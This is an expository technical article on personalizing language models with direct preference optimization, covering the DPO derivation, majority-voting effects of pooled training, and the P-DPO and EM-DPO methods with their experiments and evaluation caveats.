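# Personalizing language models by direct preference optimization, without a separate reward model

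## Preference training without a reward model, and how a user enters it

Personalizing a language model means fitting its answers to one person's preferences, such as how long or formal she likes them and how much she wants explained. Developers already use preference training to fit models to people in general. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely. Normally they pool everyone's choices, which produces one model that answers everyone in the same style. Personalization starts with recording who made each choice.

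There are two ways to personalize a language model using those named choices. A reward-based method first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer by how much the person is predicted to like it, and then uses the scores to train or steer the language model. A direct method trains the language model on the choices themselves, usually starting from direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method for preferences pooled across users. Adding a user to the mathematics takes one more symbol, but it is harder to decide what that symbol should stand for in a working system.

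### From choices to rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Researchers call this rule a policy and write it π(y | x). The reference model, π₀(y | x), is the policy before preference training. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a user u preferred.

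To get from choices to something a network can learn, most methods rely on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden worth, here the reward r(x, y, u) that user u attaches to answer y, and that the user picks the better answer more reliably the wider the gap:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

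The logistic function σ converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user prefers the answer with the higher reward. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives both the formula and this property. The formula also doesn't distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers, since either can produce a wide gap. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, model students who choose between answers in different teaching styles, and give each student a hidden set of tastes. They represent consistency as a separate multiplier on the gap, but use the same value for every student.

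In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit r first. They take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, put a layer on top that outputs a single number, and train it until the numbers predict the recorded choices. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy toward the high scorers. Without a brake, this would drive the policy toward odd texts on which the reward model is simply wrong, so the objective charges for distance from the reference model. For one prompt and one user, the policy should maximize

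E[ r(x, y, u) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E averages over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy piles probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the price: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets the rewards dominate.

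### Taking the reward model out

DPO exploits the fact that this objective has a solution one can write down. Folding the reward into the logarithm turns the objective into

−β · E[ log( π(y | x, u) / ( π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Its only fault is that its values, summed over all answers, come to some number other than 1. Call that sum Z(x, u), divide by it, and name the result q:

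q(y | x, u) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β) / Z(x, u)

The objective now equals β log Z(x, u) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = q. So q is the best policy for user u. It is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the user's reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

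On its own this is little help, because Z(x, u) is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it. The useful step is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y, u) = β log( q(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x, u)

Now subtract the rewards of the two answers in a preference pair. Both answer the same prompt and the same user judged both, so the Z term has the same value in each and drops out:

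r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u) = β log( q(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( q(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x) )

The Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Substitute it, put the policy under training, π, in place of q, and the probability of a recorded choice depends on the language model alone. For a pair in which u preferred A, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log( π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x) ) )

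which is the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier. Each training step needs the probabilities of two existing texts under the policy and under the frozen reference model. It needs no sampling, and there is no reinforcement learning left to do.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that each such step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's weight is large while the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks toward zero once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Without this weight, training could make the language model degenerate. With a user index, the step applies to the policy for user u, and how much it also changes the policy for other users depends on what the users share.

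The implicit reward, β log( π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ), is the score that a DPO-trained policy assigns to an answer by making it more or less likely than the reference model does. It differs from the user's reward by the missing Z term, which limits how it can be used. Suppose one user likes two answers equally and another dislikes both equally. Both users choose between them at random, so if those are the only two answers, both end up with the same policy and with implicit rewards of zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. When the reward also depends on the user, that term can too.

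An implicit reward of 2 for one user and 1 for another is therefore no evidence about which user is happier, and scores on different prompts can't be compared either. Averaging satisfaction over users, or setting one cut-off for a good enough answer, requires other data. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem, because the choices still don't determine that term, even though the network's output includes some value for it.

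### What pooled training does to dissenters

Dropping the index u means assuming that every user is equally likely to prefer A to B. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this assumption preference uniformity, and a small example shows its drawback.

Ten users judge the same pair, and seven choose A while three choose B. A pooled model fits a single reward gap for all of them. The best fit gives A a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives A and B equal odds, the best policy favors A by exp(0.85/0.5), or (7/3)², about 5.4 to 1. It gives everyone A about 84% of the time. The implicit rewards are 0.26 for A and −0.59 for B, which differ by the same 0.85. A pooled reward model followed by reinforcement learning has the same optimal policy, so it has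 the same problem as DPO.

Li and colleagues used β = 0.5 in their summarization experiments, and many developers use lower values. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two answers, the best policy gives each a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a population split 80 to 20 yields a policy that gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time, and the three dissenters in the example above would see B about twice in ten thousand answers. With no penalty (β = 0), even a 51 to 49 split yields a policy that always gives the majority answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

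Li and colleagues put the matter into two lemmas. The majority-voting lemma covers any pair in the training data: the pooled fit gives an answer a probability equal to the share of judges who chose it. The other lemma compares a majority group with a minority group that has different preferences, and says that the pooled estimate always lies further from the minority's true preference, and more so as the majority grows. The proof takes two lines. The pooled probability is an average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by group size, so each group's distance from it equals the other group's share times the gap between the groups. In the example, the seven sit 0.3 away and the three sit 0.7 away. (When the groups are the same size the distances tie, although the lemma as printed has a strict inequality there too.)

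"Majority voting" is a slightly loose name, because the fit reproduces the vote share faithfully and the low β in the policy step then turns that share into something near winner-take-all. The lemma assumes a reward function that can take any value on any pair. When each pair has only one judge, the pooling happens across similar prompts instead of within a pair, which makes the harm harder to see but does not remove it.

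Pooling is sometimes right. Li and colleagues accept it for things most people agree on, such as factual accuracy and safety. Slocum and colleagues add that if disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority cleans up the data. In one widely used set of preference pairs, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. Whether to pool the three users' preferences therefore depends largely on whether they would choose B again tomorrow.

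Another approach still pools users' preferences but aims for varied answers. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, which lets a policy reproduce the vote share, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* defines a "preference matching" policy with a similar aim. On the ten-user pair, such a policy would answer A 70% of the time. This represents the population better but does little for individuals, because the seven users who chose A would now get B in 30% of answers, as would the three who chose B. On average, a user would get the preferred answer 58% of the time, down from 64% under the lopsided policy. Only a policy that depends on u can give all ten users what they chose.

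If each user has a separate reward gap, each gap in the example rests on a single click. The Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best value for a user who has chosen A once and never B, so the fit keeps widening the gap until something stops it, and it treats an accidental click as a strong preference. Personal methods therefore have to use information from other users, the reference model, or both.

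### Where the user sits

A working system has to store u in a form that changes the model's computation. Direct methods store it as an embedding, adapter weights or text in the prompt. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) classifies personalization methods in much the same way, but also includes steering the model during generation and routing users by group.

A user embedding is one or a few learned vectors that the system places before the prompt as if they were extra words. The network's weights are the same for every user, and the embedding shifts the probabilities of all the text that follows. Li and colleagues' P-DPO works this way.

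An adapter changes the weights, so each user in effect runs a slightly different network on the same prompt. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of big matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input v produces Wv + BAv instead of Wv. Training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner width, or rank, of 8 hold 65,536 between them.

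B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. If the base model is also the reference model, every implicit reward starts at zero and switching the adapter off recovers π₀. To change adapters, a system subtracts one product from the weights and adds another. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues' adapter takes up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A LoRA adapter isn't necessarily personal. Li and colleagues, for example, train one that all their users share, alongside the embeddings. An adapter trained for and used by a single user is called a private adapter.

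A system can personalize a model through the prompt, without training it separately for each user. The system places a profile of the user, or examples of her past choices, before the question, and the model conditions on that text. Preference training across many users can teach the model to use such text well.

The choice of how to represent a user matters most for unseen users. A user is seen if their feedback was in the training data and unseen otherwise. A learned vector or private adapter must be fitted to a user's own data, so an unseen user starts with a generic version. Text works as soon as there is something to write down about the user.

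### Two measures, and the trouble with model judges

Implicit-reward accuracy is the easier measure to compute. Researchers hold back some of a user's preference pairs and count how often the trained policy gives the chosen answer a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Z doesn't have to be computed, because it cancels within each pair. Guessing scores 50%. Li and colleagues tested ordinary pooled DPO on summaries of forum posts, using ten annotators with simulated preferences. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The pooled policy gave the longer summary a higher reward in about three quarters of pairs, whoever the user was, so its accuracy was about 75% for the seven and 25% for the three.

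This kind of accuracy measures how well a policy ranks existing texts, and a policy that ranks well can still write poorly. It also generalizes imperfectly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested implicit rewards in five settings unlike the training data and found that accuracy was 3% lower on average, and 7% lower at worst, than with an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that implicit reward models often generalize worse than explicit ones.

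Win rate evaluates the text that a method generates. Two methods answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer each time, and a method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The score depends on how ties are counted. In one of their experiments, Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both methods. If a fifth of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, each method scores 60%, so a score above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that one method won more often than the other. Spohn and colleagues leave ties out and report the ratio of wins to losses.

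The judge is usually another language model, because human raters are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against human raters on summaries. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 67% of the comparisons that involved DPO, while the humans agreed with each other on 65%. The win rate also depended on the wording of GPT-4's instructions. When they asked only for the better summary, GPT-4 gave DPO a 47% win rate, compared with 58% from the human raters, because it favored longer and more repetitive text than they did. Asking for concision as well raised GPT-4's figure to 54%.

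Judging on behalf of one particular person is harder. Puech and colleagues had a model play students described in a written profile. Because the model was sensitive to the order and labels of the answers, they averaged over both orders and both labelings. On 204 comparisons, it agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with another 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This is reassuring only about the narrow skill of guessing what a described person would pick about as well as another outsider can.

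Results are worse with data from real users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, drew user attributes from real conversations and had three annotators compare personalized answers with generic ones. The annotators found 54.6% of the personalized answers no better. All five model judges gave higher marks than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37. That correlation is low partly because the annotators were rating for other people and correlated with each other at just 0.325. Noise in their ratings does not explain the judges' higher marks, though. Several open-weight judges gave extra credit to answers that explicitly mentioned a user's interests, which the annotators hardly rewarded.

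In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 21 researchers try a tool that writes personalized literature reports and rate its output. Model judges predicting those ratings never did better than always guessing the most common one. Rating reports is fairly different from choosing between two chat answers, but few closer tests with real users exist. Balepur and colleagues found that two of 31 personalization papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2025 ran studies with real end users.

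A judge may also mistake a generally polished answer for a personalized one. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, and the judge's personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. To correct for this, they invent the users' preferences with a hidden random table that links traits in a user's prompts to preferences about style. Enthusiastic prompts may go with a liking for persuasive answers in one run and a dislike of them in the next. Any bias in the judge then cancels out on average, and a model that ignores the user has an expected win rate of exactly 50%. Because the users are artificial, the test can show whether a method infers preferences from evidence, but not whether it would please a real person.

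## One shared model with a learned embedding for each user: P-DPO

P-DPO uses one language model for everybody and represents each user with a few learned vectors placed before the prompt. Li and colleagues present it as one case of a broader design, personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), which adds to an ordinary language model a small "user model" that turns information about a person into vectors. Training updates both models together on preference pairs that record which user made the choice. Some earlier methods trained a separate model for each kind of preference, such as friendliness or completeness, which required listing the kinds in advance. P-DPO needs no list, because the vectors can encode whatever distinguishes one user's choices from another's, including differences nobody has named.

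### From a user ID to a few vectors

P-DPO usually gives each user ten vectors, each the same size as the vector that represents a token (a word or part of a word). Gradient descent adjusts them, like any other weights, to make the user's recorded choices more probable. Researchers call this soft prompting.

The user model takes a user identifier, such as an account number, and optionally some text about the user, such as her age, her occupation or a stated wish for short answers. It uses the identifier to look up the learned vectors. It passes the text through the language model's own word embeddings, which amounts to putting the text before the prompt. The learned vectors are meant to capture preferences that show in people's choices but that they would not think to write down.

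Li and colleagues propose three ways of looking up the vectors. The uniform user model returns the same vectors for every identifier, or none at all, and this brings back ordinary DPO. The individualized user model gives user u

e(u) = e₀ + o(u)

where e₀ is common to everyone and o(u) is an offset that belongs to that user. The cluster-based user model stores K sets of vectors, V₁ to V_K, and gives each user a weight on every set:

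e(u) = w₁(u)·V₁ + … + w_K(u)·V_K

The word "cluster" is slightly misleading. Users fall into clusters only if each of them puts all their weight on one set, which training doesn't require, so they generally spread out over a K-dimensional space. The advantage of this version is that every user's pairs help shape the K sets, whereas an individual offset is trained only on its owner's pairs. Each new user also adds only K numbers to the system.

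### A loss with two halves

Take a pair in which user u preferred A to B, and write Δ(u) for the implicit reward of A minus that of B, so that the DPO loss is −log σ( Δ(u) ). P-DPO computes it twice, once with the user's own vectors and once with the vectors of a generic user, numbered 0:

loss = −α · log σ( Δ(u) ) − (1 − α) · log σ( Δ(0) )

The first term fits the policy to the person who made the choice, while the second treats the choice as if it came from an unknown user. Summed over the whole dataset, the second term is the pooled DPO loss, so the generic vectors produce the pooled policy, including its majority voting. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. The reference model π₀ receives neither the vectors nor the description.

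An unseen user has no vectors of her own, so the system gives her e₀, plus her description if there is one. The first term alone would not determine e₀. Under the individualized user model, one can add any vectors to e₀ and subtract them from every offset without changing any seen user's sum e₀ + o(u). The first term then stays the same, but unseen users get a different e₀. The second term is the only part of the loss in which the language model runs on e₀ by itself.

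Li and colleagues checked this by setting α to 1, which removes the second term, in the summarization experiment described below. Accuracy on unseen workers then fluctuated widely during training, although it finished at 54.9%, close to the 55.3% with both terms. Accuracy on seen workers rose slightly, from 91.0% to 93.5%. The second term therefore slightly lowers accuracy for seen users but makes the policy more stable for new ones. This stability shows in the training curves but hardly at all in the final scores, so a developer who happened to stop training at a good point might do about as well without the second term.

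### Ten workers who care only about length

The first experiment uses the ten simulated workers from the previous section, seven of whom always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. To create them, Li and colleagues took the ten workers who had judged the most comparisons in TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and replaced their choices with these preferences. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using LoRA, and gave it the workers' IDs but no descriptions of them.

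P-DPO ranked 91% of these workers' held-back pairs correctly with either the individualized user model or a cluster-based one (K = 5), while ordinary DPO ranked 59% correctly. For the three minority workers, P-DPO scored 94% and ordinary DPO 25%; for the majority, they scored 89% and 75%. Overall, ordinary DPO did worse than the simple rule "longer is better", which would have scored about 68% because that share of the test pairs came from majority workers. The conflicting labels had made ordinary DPO less accurate even on the preference that most workers shared. With 40 workers, split 26 to 14, P-DPO scored 92% to 93% and ordinary DPO 55%.

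On workers outside the training data, both methods scored about 55%. P-DPO works as intended here, since its generic vectors are meant to reproduce pooled DPO. But a new user with no description gains nothing from other users' personal vectors, and Li and colleagues did not test how quickly they could fit vectors to that user afterwards.

Their ablations, in which they changed one part of the design at a time, all use the ten workers:

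| Version of P-DPO | Seen workers | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualized, ten vectors, α = 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| One vector instead of ten | 88.8% | 85.9% | 94.2% |
| α = 1 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| No common part e₀ | 88.9% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Cluster-based, K = 5 | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Cluster-based, K = 2 | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% |

One vector per user works nearly as well as ten, which makes sense when the only thing to learn about a worker is whether she prefers longer or shorter responses. Leaving out e₀ lowers performance by two points and slows learning, because the model then has to learn what users have in common separately in each offset.

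Li and colleagues attribute the odd K = 2 result to a lack of flexibility, but two sets of vectors ought to be enough for two tastes. One set could represent "long" and the other "short", with the generic user somewhere in between. The minority figure of 51% also has a standard error of 9 points over three workers, so results probably varied widely between them. It looks more likely that training got stuck than that the model lacked flexibility. This suggests setting K well above the expected number of tastes, and Li and colleagues used 10 and 100 for real users.

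The experiment shows that a few vectors can switch one model between opposite behaviors. It doesn't test whether they can learn weak, inconsistent preferences from a few comparisons, because the simulated workers never contradicted themselves, differed in only one respect, and supplied an average of more than two thousand comparisons each.

### The empty summaries

When Li and colleagues had the trained policy summarize 50 posts, it wrote long summaries for the seven majority workers. For the other three, it always ended the text immediately and produced an empty summary, even though the training data contained no empty summaries.

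The P-DPO paper counts empty summaries as a success for a worker who always chooses the shorter summary. Such a worker chooses it with probability 1, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means an infinite reward gap between the shorter summary and the longer one. An empty summary is the shortest possible, so it has the highest reward.

The KL penalty does not prevent empty summaries either. Suppose the reference model leaves a summary empty once in a million times. A policy that always does so incurs a penalty of β · log(1,000,000), which is 6.9 at the β of 0.5 used here. It beats the reference model if the user's reward for an empty summary exceeds her reward for an ordinary one by more than 6.9, which means she would choose the empty one 999 times out of 1,000. The simulated workers meet this condition by construction, so the empty summary is optimal for them.

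The people these simulated users stand in for almost certainly don't want empty answers. Suppose two workers always pick the shorter of two real summaries, but one would be happiest with a blank page and the other wants the gist in as few words as possible. Their recorded choices are identical, so any method that learns only from those choices gives both of them the same policy. The pairs contain no evidence about preferences for anything shorter than the shortest summary in the data, and the empty answers come from extending a trend past that point. On this view, the empty answers are a result of over-optimization, even though they are correct by the simulation's definition.

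*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes a more general problem. When no policy of the kind being trained can represent the reward behind the choices, DPO can reverse the order of preferences or lower the policy's reward, and the outcome depends heavily on which pairs the data include. A language model can't represent an infinite reward gap, because it never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. A better test would simulate workers with a favorite length, say fifteen words, and check whether the policy settles on that length.

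### Six opposed profiles

The second experiment requires more learning and has no such degenerate answer. Li and colleagues used the data behind Personalized Soups, an earlier method that merges separately trained models. In these data, GPT-4 compares pairs of answers to everyday instructions according to one of six one-sentence preferences. The preferences form three opposed pairs: answers for an elementary school pupil or for a PhD student, concise or very informative, friendly or unfriendly. Each preference counts as one user. Tulu-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, generated all the answers and is also the reference model.

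P-DPO received user numbers and choices but not the sentences. GPT-4, given the relevant sentence, then judged P-DPO's answers to 50 new instructions against those from the reference model, ordinary DPO, and the reference model with the user's sentence in its prompt.

| User's preference | Win rate over reference model | Over ordinary DPO | Over reference model told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
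| 1. For a school pupil | 92% | 96% | 73% |
| 2. For a PhD student | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| 3. Concise | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 4. Very informative | 60% | 63% | 48% |
| 5. Friendly and funny | 96% | 100% | 59% |
| 6. Unfriendly | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Mean | 89% | 91% | 70% |

In the first two columns, ordinary DPO trained on six contradictory sets of choices does no better than the model it started from. This is expected, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't be both friendly and unfriendly.

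The unpersonalized models come closest to P-DPO for user 4, probably because they already give fairly full answers, which leaves less to gain. With 50 instructions per user, the win rates of 48% for user 4 and 59% for user 5 in the last column are both compatible with a true rate of 50%, so P-DPO clearly beat the prompted model for four of the six users.

Li and colleagues call the prompted model an oracle because it has the true preference written out. It is a weaker baseline than the name suggests, since it is a small model with no preference training, and its losses may reflect how poorly it follows a style instruction. Ordinary DPO trained with each user's sentence in the prompt would have been a closer comparison, but they left it out of this experiment. GPT-4 also supplied both the training choices and the verdicts, following the same sentences. The 70% shows that P-DPO learned GPT-4's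 interpretation of six short sentences from roughly nine thousand choices per user. The experiment did not test whether a person with the same tastes would have agreed with GPT-4.

### PRISM, with GPT-4o as the judge

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, comes from 1,500 real participants in 75 countries. They each wrote a short statement of how they wanted an AI model to behave and filled in a survey about themselves, and together they held 8,011 conversations with a range of models. In the opening turn, they rated up to four answers to their own prompt and continued with the one they rated highest. Li and colleagues made a preference pair from each turn, leaving 6,431 pairs for training, only a handful per person. They kept all the conversations of some participants out of training so that those participants could serve as unseen users.

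In this experiment, every method, including ordinary DPO, had the participants' descriptions and statements in the prompt. P-DPO, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also had the learned vectors, so the comparison isolates their effect. GPT-4o judged the answers in the role of each participant, using the profile, the participant's written feedback and other choices from the same conversation. P-DPO's win rate over ordinary DPO was 64% with the individualized user model, 62% with ten sets of vectors and 66% with a hundred. Against the answers that participants had chosen, P-DPO won 61% to 62% of the time and ordinary DPO won 42%.

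These win rates are weak evidence because they rest on 76 answers for 20 people and count a tie as a win for both sides. The 64% means that P-DPO won or tied 49 times and lost 27. If 22 of those 49 were ties, the two methods did equally well, and Li and colleagues do not report the number of ties. Half of the 20 people were unseen users, for whom P-DPO has no personal vectors and uses the generic ones instead. The win rates combine seen and unseen users, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from learning about individual users.

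The win rate can vary considerably with the test sample. In a further run, Li and colleagues tested P-DPO without the descriptions, using only the vectors, with K = 10. On the same 76 answers, it won or tied against ordinary DPO 39 times and lost 37 times, a win rate of 51% with ties included. If more than two of the 39 were ties, it lost more often than it won. On 256 turns from 70 randomly chosen participants, the same model's win rate was 65%.

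One example in their appendix shows the kind of replies the judge compared. A participant who wants a good listener writes that drinking alcohol is not a sin. Ordinary DPO answers with a list of conversation games. P-DPO's reply opens "You're expressing your personal opinion on the topic of drinking alcohol" and asks why the participant holds that view. Li and colleagues find this reply friendly and attentive throughout. It does stay on the subject, but few people would find its opening friendly.

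None of the three experiments compared P-DPO with a reward-based method, although the paper describes how to build one. The same user vectors can be placed in front of a reward model's input, or a single user vector can serve as its final layer. The reward model's scores can then be used to pick the best of several sampled answers or to train the policy. The experiments therefore support P-DPO over pooled training and simple prompting, but they don't show whether skipping the reward model hurts performance.

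### PRISM, with the participants as judges

Two years after the original study, PRISM's organizers invited its participants back. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used P-DPO to train a model on the choices participants had made in PRISM, and 530 of those participants evaluated it. Liu Leqi worked on both P-DPO and PRISM-X, but the participants judged the models without knowing which was which.

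Each participant talked to four models side by side: Llama 3.1 8B as released, the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, the same model after P-DPO with that participant's own vectors, and a Llama with no further training but with a profile of the participant in its prompt. The P-DPO settings were close to the original ones, with ten vectors per user, K = 10 and α = 0.5, and the P-DPO model received no description of the user. Participants had four conversations, one of them on emotional wellbeing, a subject not in the training data.

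On the first answer, participants picked P-DPO 31.8% of the time, ordinary DPO 28.5%, the released model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap between P-DPO and ordinary DPO is 0.113, which implies that participants would prefer P-DPO to ordinary DPO about 53% of the time (σ(0.113)). This is the closest human result to GPT-4o's 62% to 66%, though the set-ups differ, since ordinary DPO had no descriptions here either. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value for the difference is 0.054, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

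After whole conversations, participants' rankings of P-DPO and ordinary DPO did not differ significantly. Their ratings on a 100-point scale did, but the difference was small. P-DPO scored 5.8 points higher than the released model, and ordinary DPO scored 4.3 points higher, so about three quarters of P-DPO's improvement came from training on other people's choices. In hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription, participants offered 43 cents more for P-DPO than for the released model, and 33 cents more for ordinary DPO.

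Old data seems unlikely to explain the small gain, since 92% of the participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still held. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's tastes overlap more than one might think, and that pooled training already personalizes a little because people's prompts reveal something about what they like. The small number of choices per participant probably also limits the gain.

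Participants were partly rewarding length. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer opening answers than the released one, about 355 characters against 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favorite by 1.57. With length held constant, ordinary DPO lost more of its advantage than P-DPO, which stayed significantly ahead of the released model. This is the best evidence so far that the vectors hold something about a person besides a liking for long answers. A grading model also scored the two fine-tuned models as more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. People rated such answers higher on the day, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the effect over months.

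The prompting result is weak evidence about prompting in general. The models given a profile were small, the prompts were not tuned, and the answers were the shortest of the four, which accounts for most of the penalty.

Kirk and colleagues also ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, which bears on the earlier PRISM numbers. The simulated rankings matched the human ones well across all participants together, but poorly for individuals. Given the real conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite of four models 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked ordinary DPO above P-DPO, while the human participants ranked P-DPO higher. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the model listed first in its input as best in 45% of trials and the model listed last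 as best in 7%. A judge like this can tell a good method from a bad one, but its errors are larger than the gap between P-DPO and ordinary DPO.

*POPI* (2025) extends this approach by replacing the user vector u with a short written summary of the user's preferences. One model writes the summary from the user's data, and a second, shared model answers with the summary in its prompt. The answering model trains on the DPO loss. Gradients can't pass through written text, so the summarizer learns by using the answering model's loss as an external score.

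### When nobody knows what kind of user it is

P-DPO depends on user IDs, but many preference datasets lack them or have too few choices per user to learn that user's preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person belongs to one of K hidden types and train one policy per type. Their method, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that here alternates between estimating each person's type and refitting the policies to those estimates.

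It starts from K copies of the reference model and an estimated population share for each type. In the first step, the expectation step, the method works out how well each copy explains each annotator's choices. For annotator i and type k,

γ(i, k) = s_k · P_k(i) / ( s₁ · P₁(i) + … + s_K · P_K(i) )

where s_k is the share of type k and P_k(i) is the product of the probabilities that copy k gives to all of i's choices, computed from implicit rewards as in DPO. Suppose there are two types with equal shares and an annotator has made three choices. Copy 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and copy 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator belongs to type 1 with probability 0.85.

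In the maximization step, each type's share becomes the average of its γ values, and each copy trains on everyone's pairs with the DPO loss, weighting each pair by its annotator's γ for that copy. In the example, the annotator's pairs have weight 0.85 in copy 1's loss and 0.15 in copy 2's. Then the two steps repeat. The copies must start out different, because identical copies would fit every annotator equally well and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping produced by a standard clustering algorithm, and they warn that the outcome is sensitive to this starting point.

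They also prove that one choice between two answers from each person is not always enough to learn how tastes vary, however many people take part. If half the population has the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Choices among three answers can distinguish these two populations. Suppose half the people give answers A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. About 44% pick A, 44% pick C and 12% pick B, while an indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. Using an older theorem from econometrics, they show that one choice among three answers from each person is enough in general, provided that rewards are linear in known features of the answers and the answers vary enough.

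This recovers the mix of tastes in the population but doesn't identify a given person's taste, and one click is still weak evidence of that. P-DPO instead uses many varied two-way choices from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of choices needed grows with the number of features.

The EM-DPO experiments all use simulated users. In one, each user has one of three invented personalities, two of which are exact opposites, and chooses once among phrases from a personality test. With three options per choice, the best of the EM-DPO policies ranked 58% of pairs correctly for each of the two opposites, compared with 52% and 55% when users had two options. Policies trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, the largest group, ordinary DPO ranked 67% of pairs correctly and EM-DPO 63%.

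In the other experiment, simulated respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan answer 32 opinion-poll questions each, in the proportions that real polls found. EM-DPO's accuracy was between 71% and 77%, and ordinary DPO's was between 68% and 75%. EM-DPO was 3 points better for Britain, the smallest group, and 2 points worse for Indonesia. It did produce wider implicit-reward gaps than ordinary DPO, and even than policies trained with the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues read this as a sign of hidden structure within countries. But a gap can also widen because a policy has moved further from the reference model, without ranking any more pairs correctly, and the accuracy figures fit that explanation better. Both sets of figures also make the method look better than it would in practice, because each group is scored with whichever of the K policies suits it best on the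 test data. A real system would first have to work out a new user's type. The expectation step could do that from a few choices, but the experiments don't test this.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) generalizes the idea with an approximate expectation step, which assigns a type to each comparison instead of to each annotator. It includes a proof that training converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

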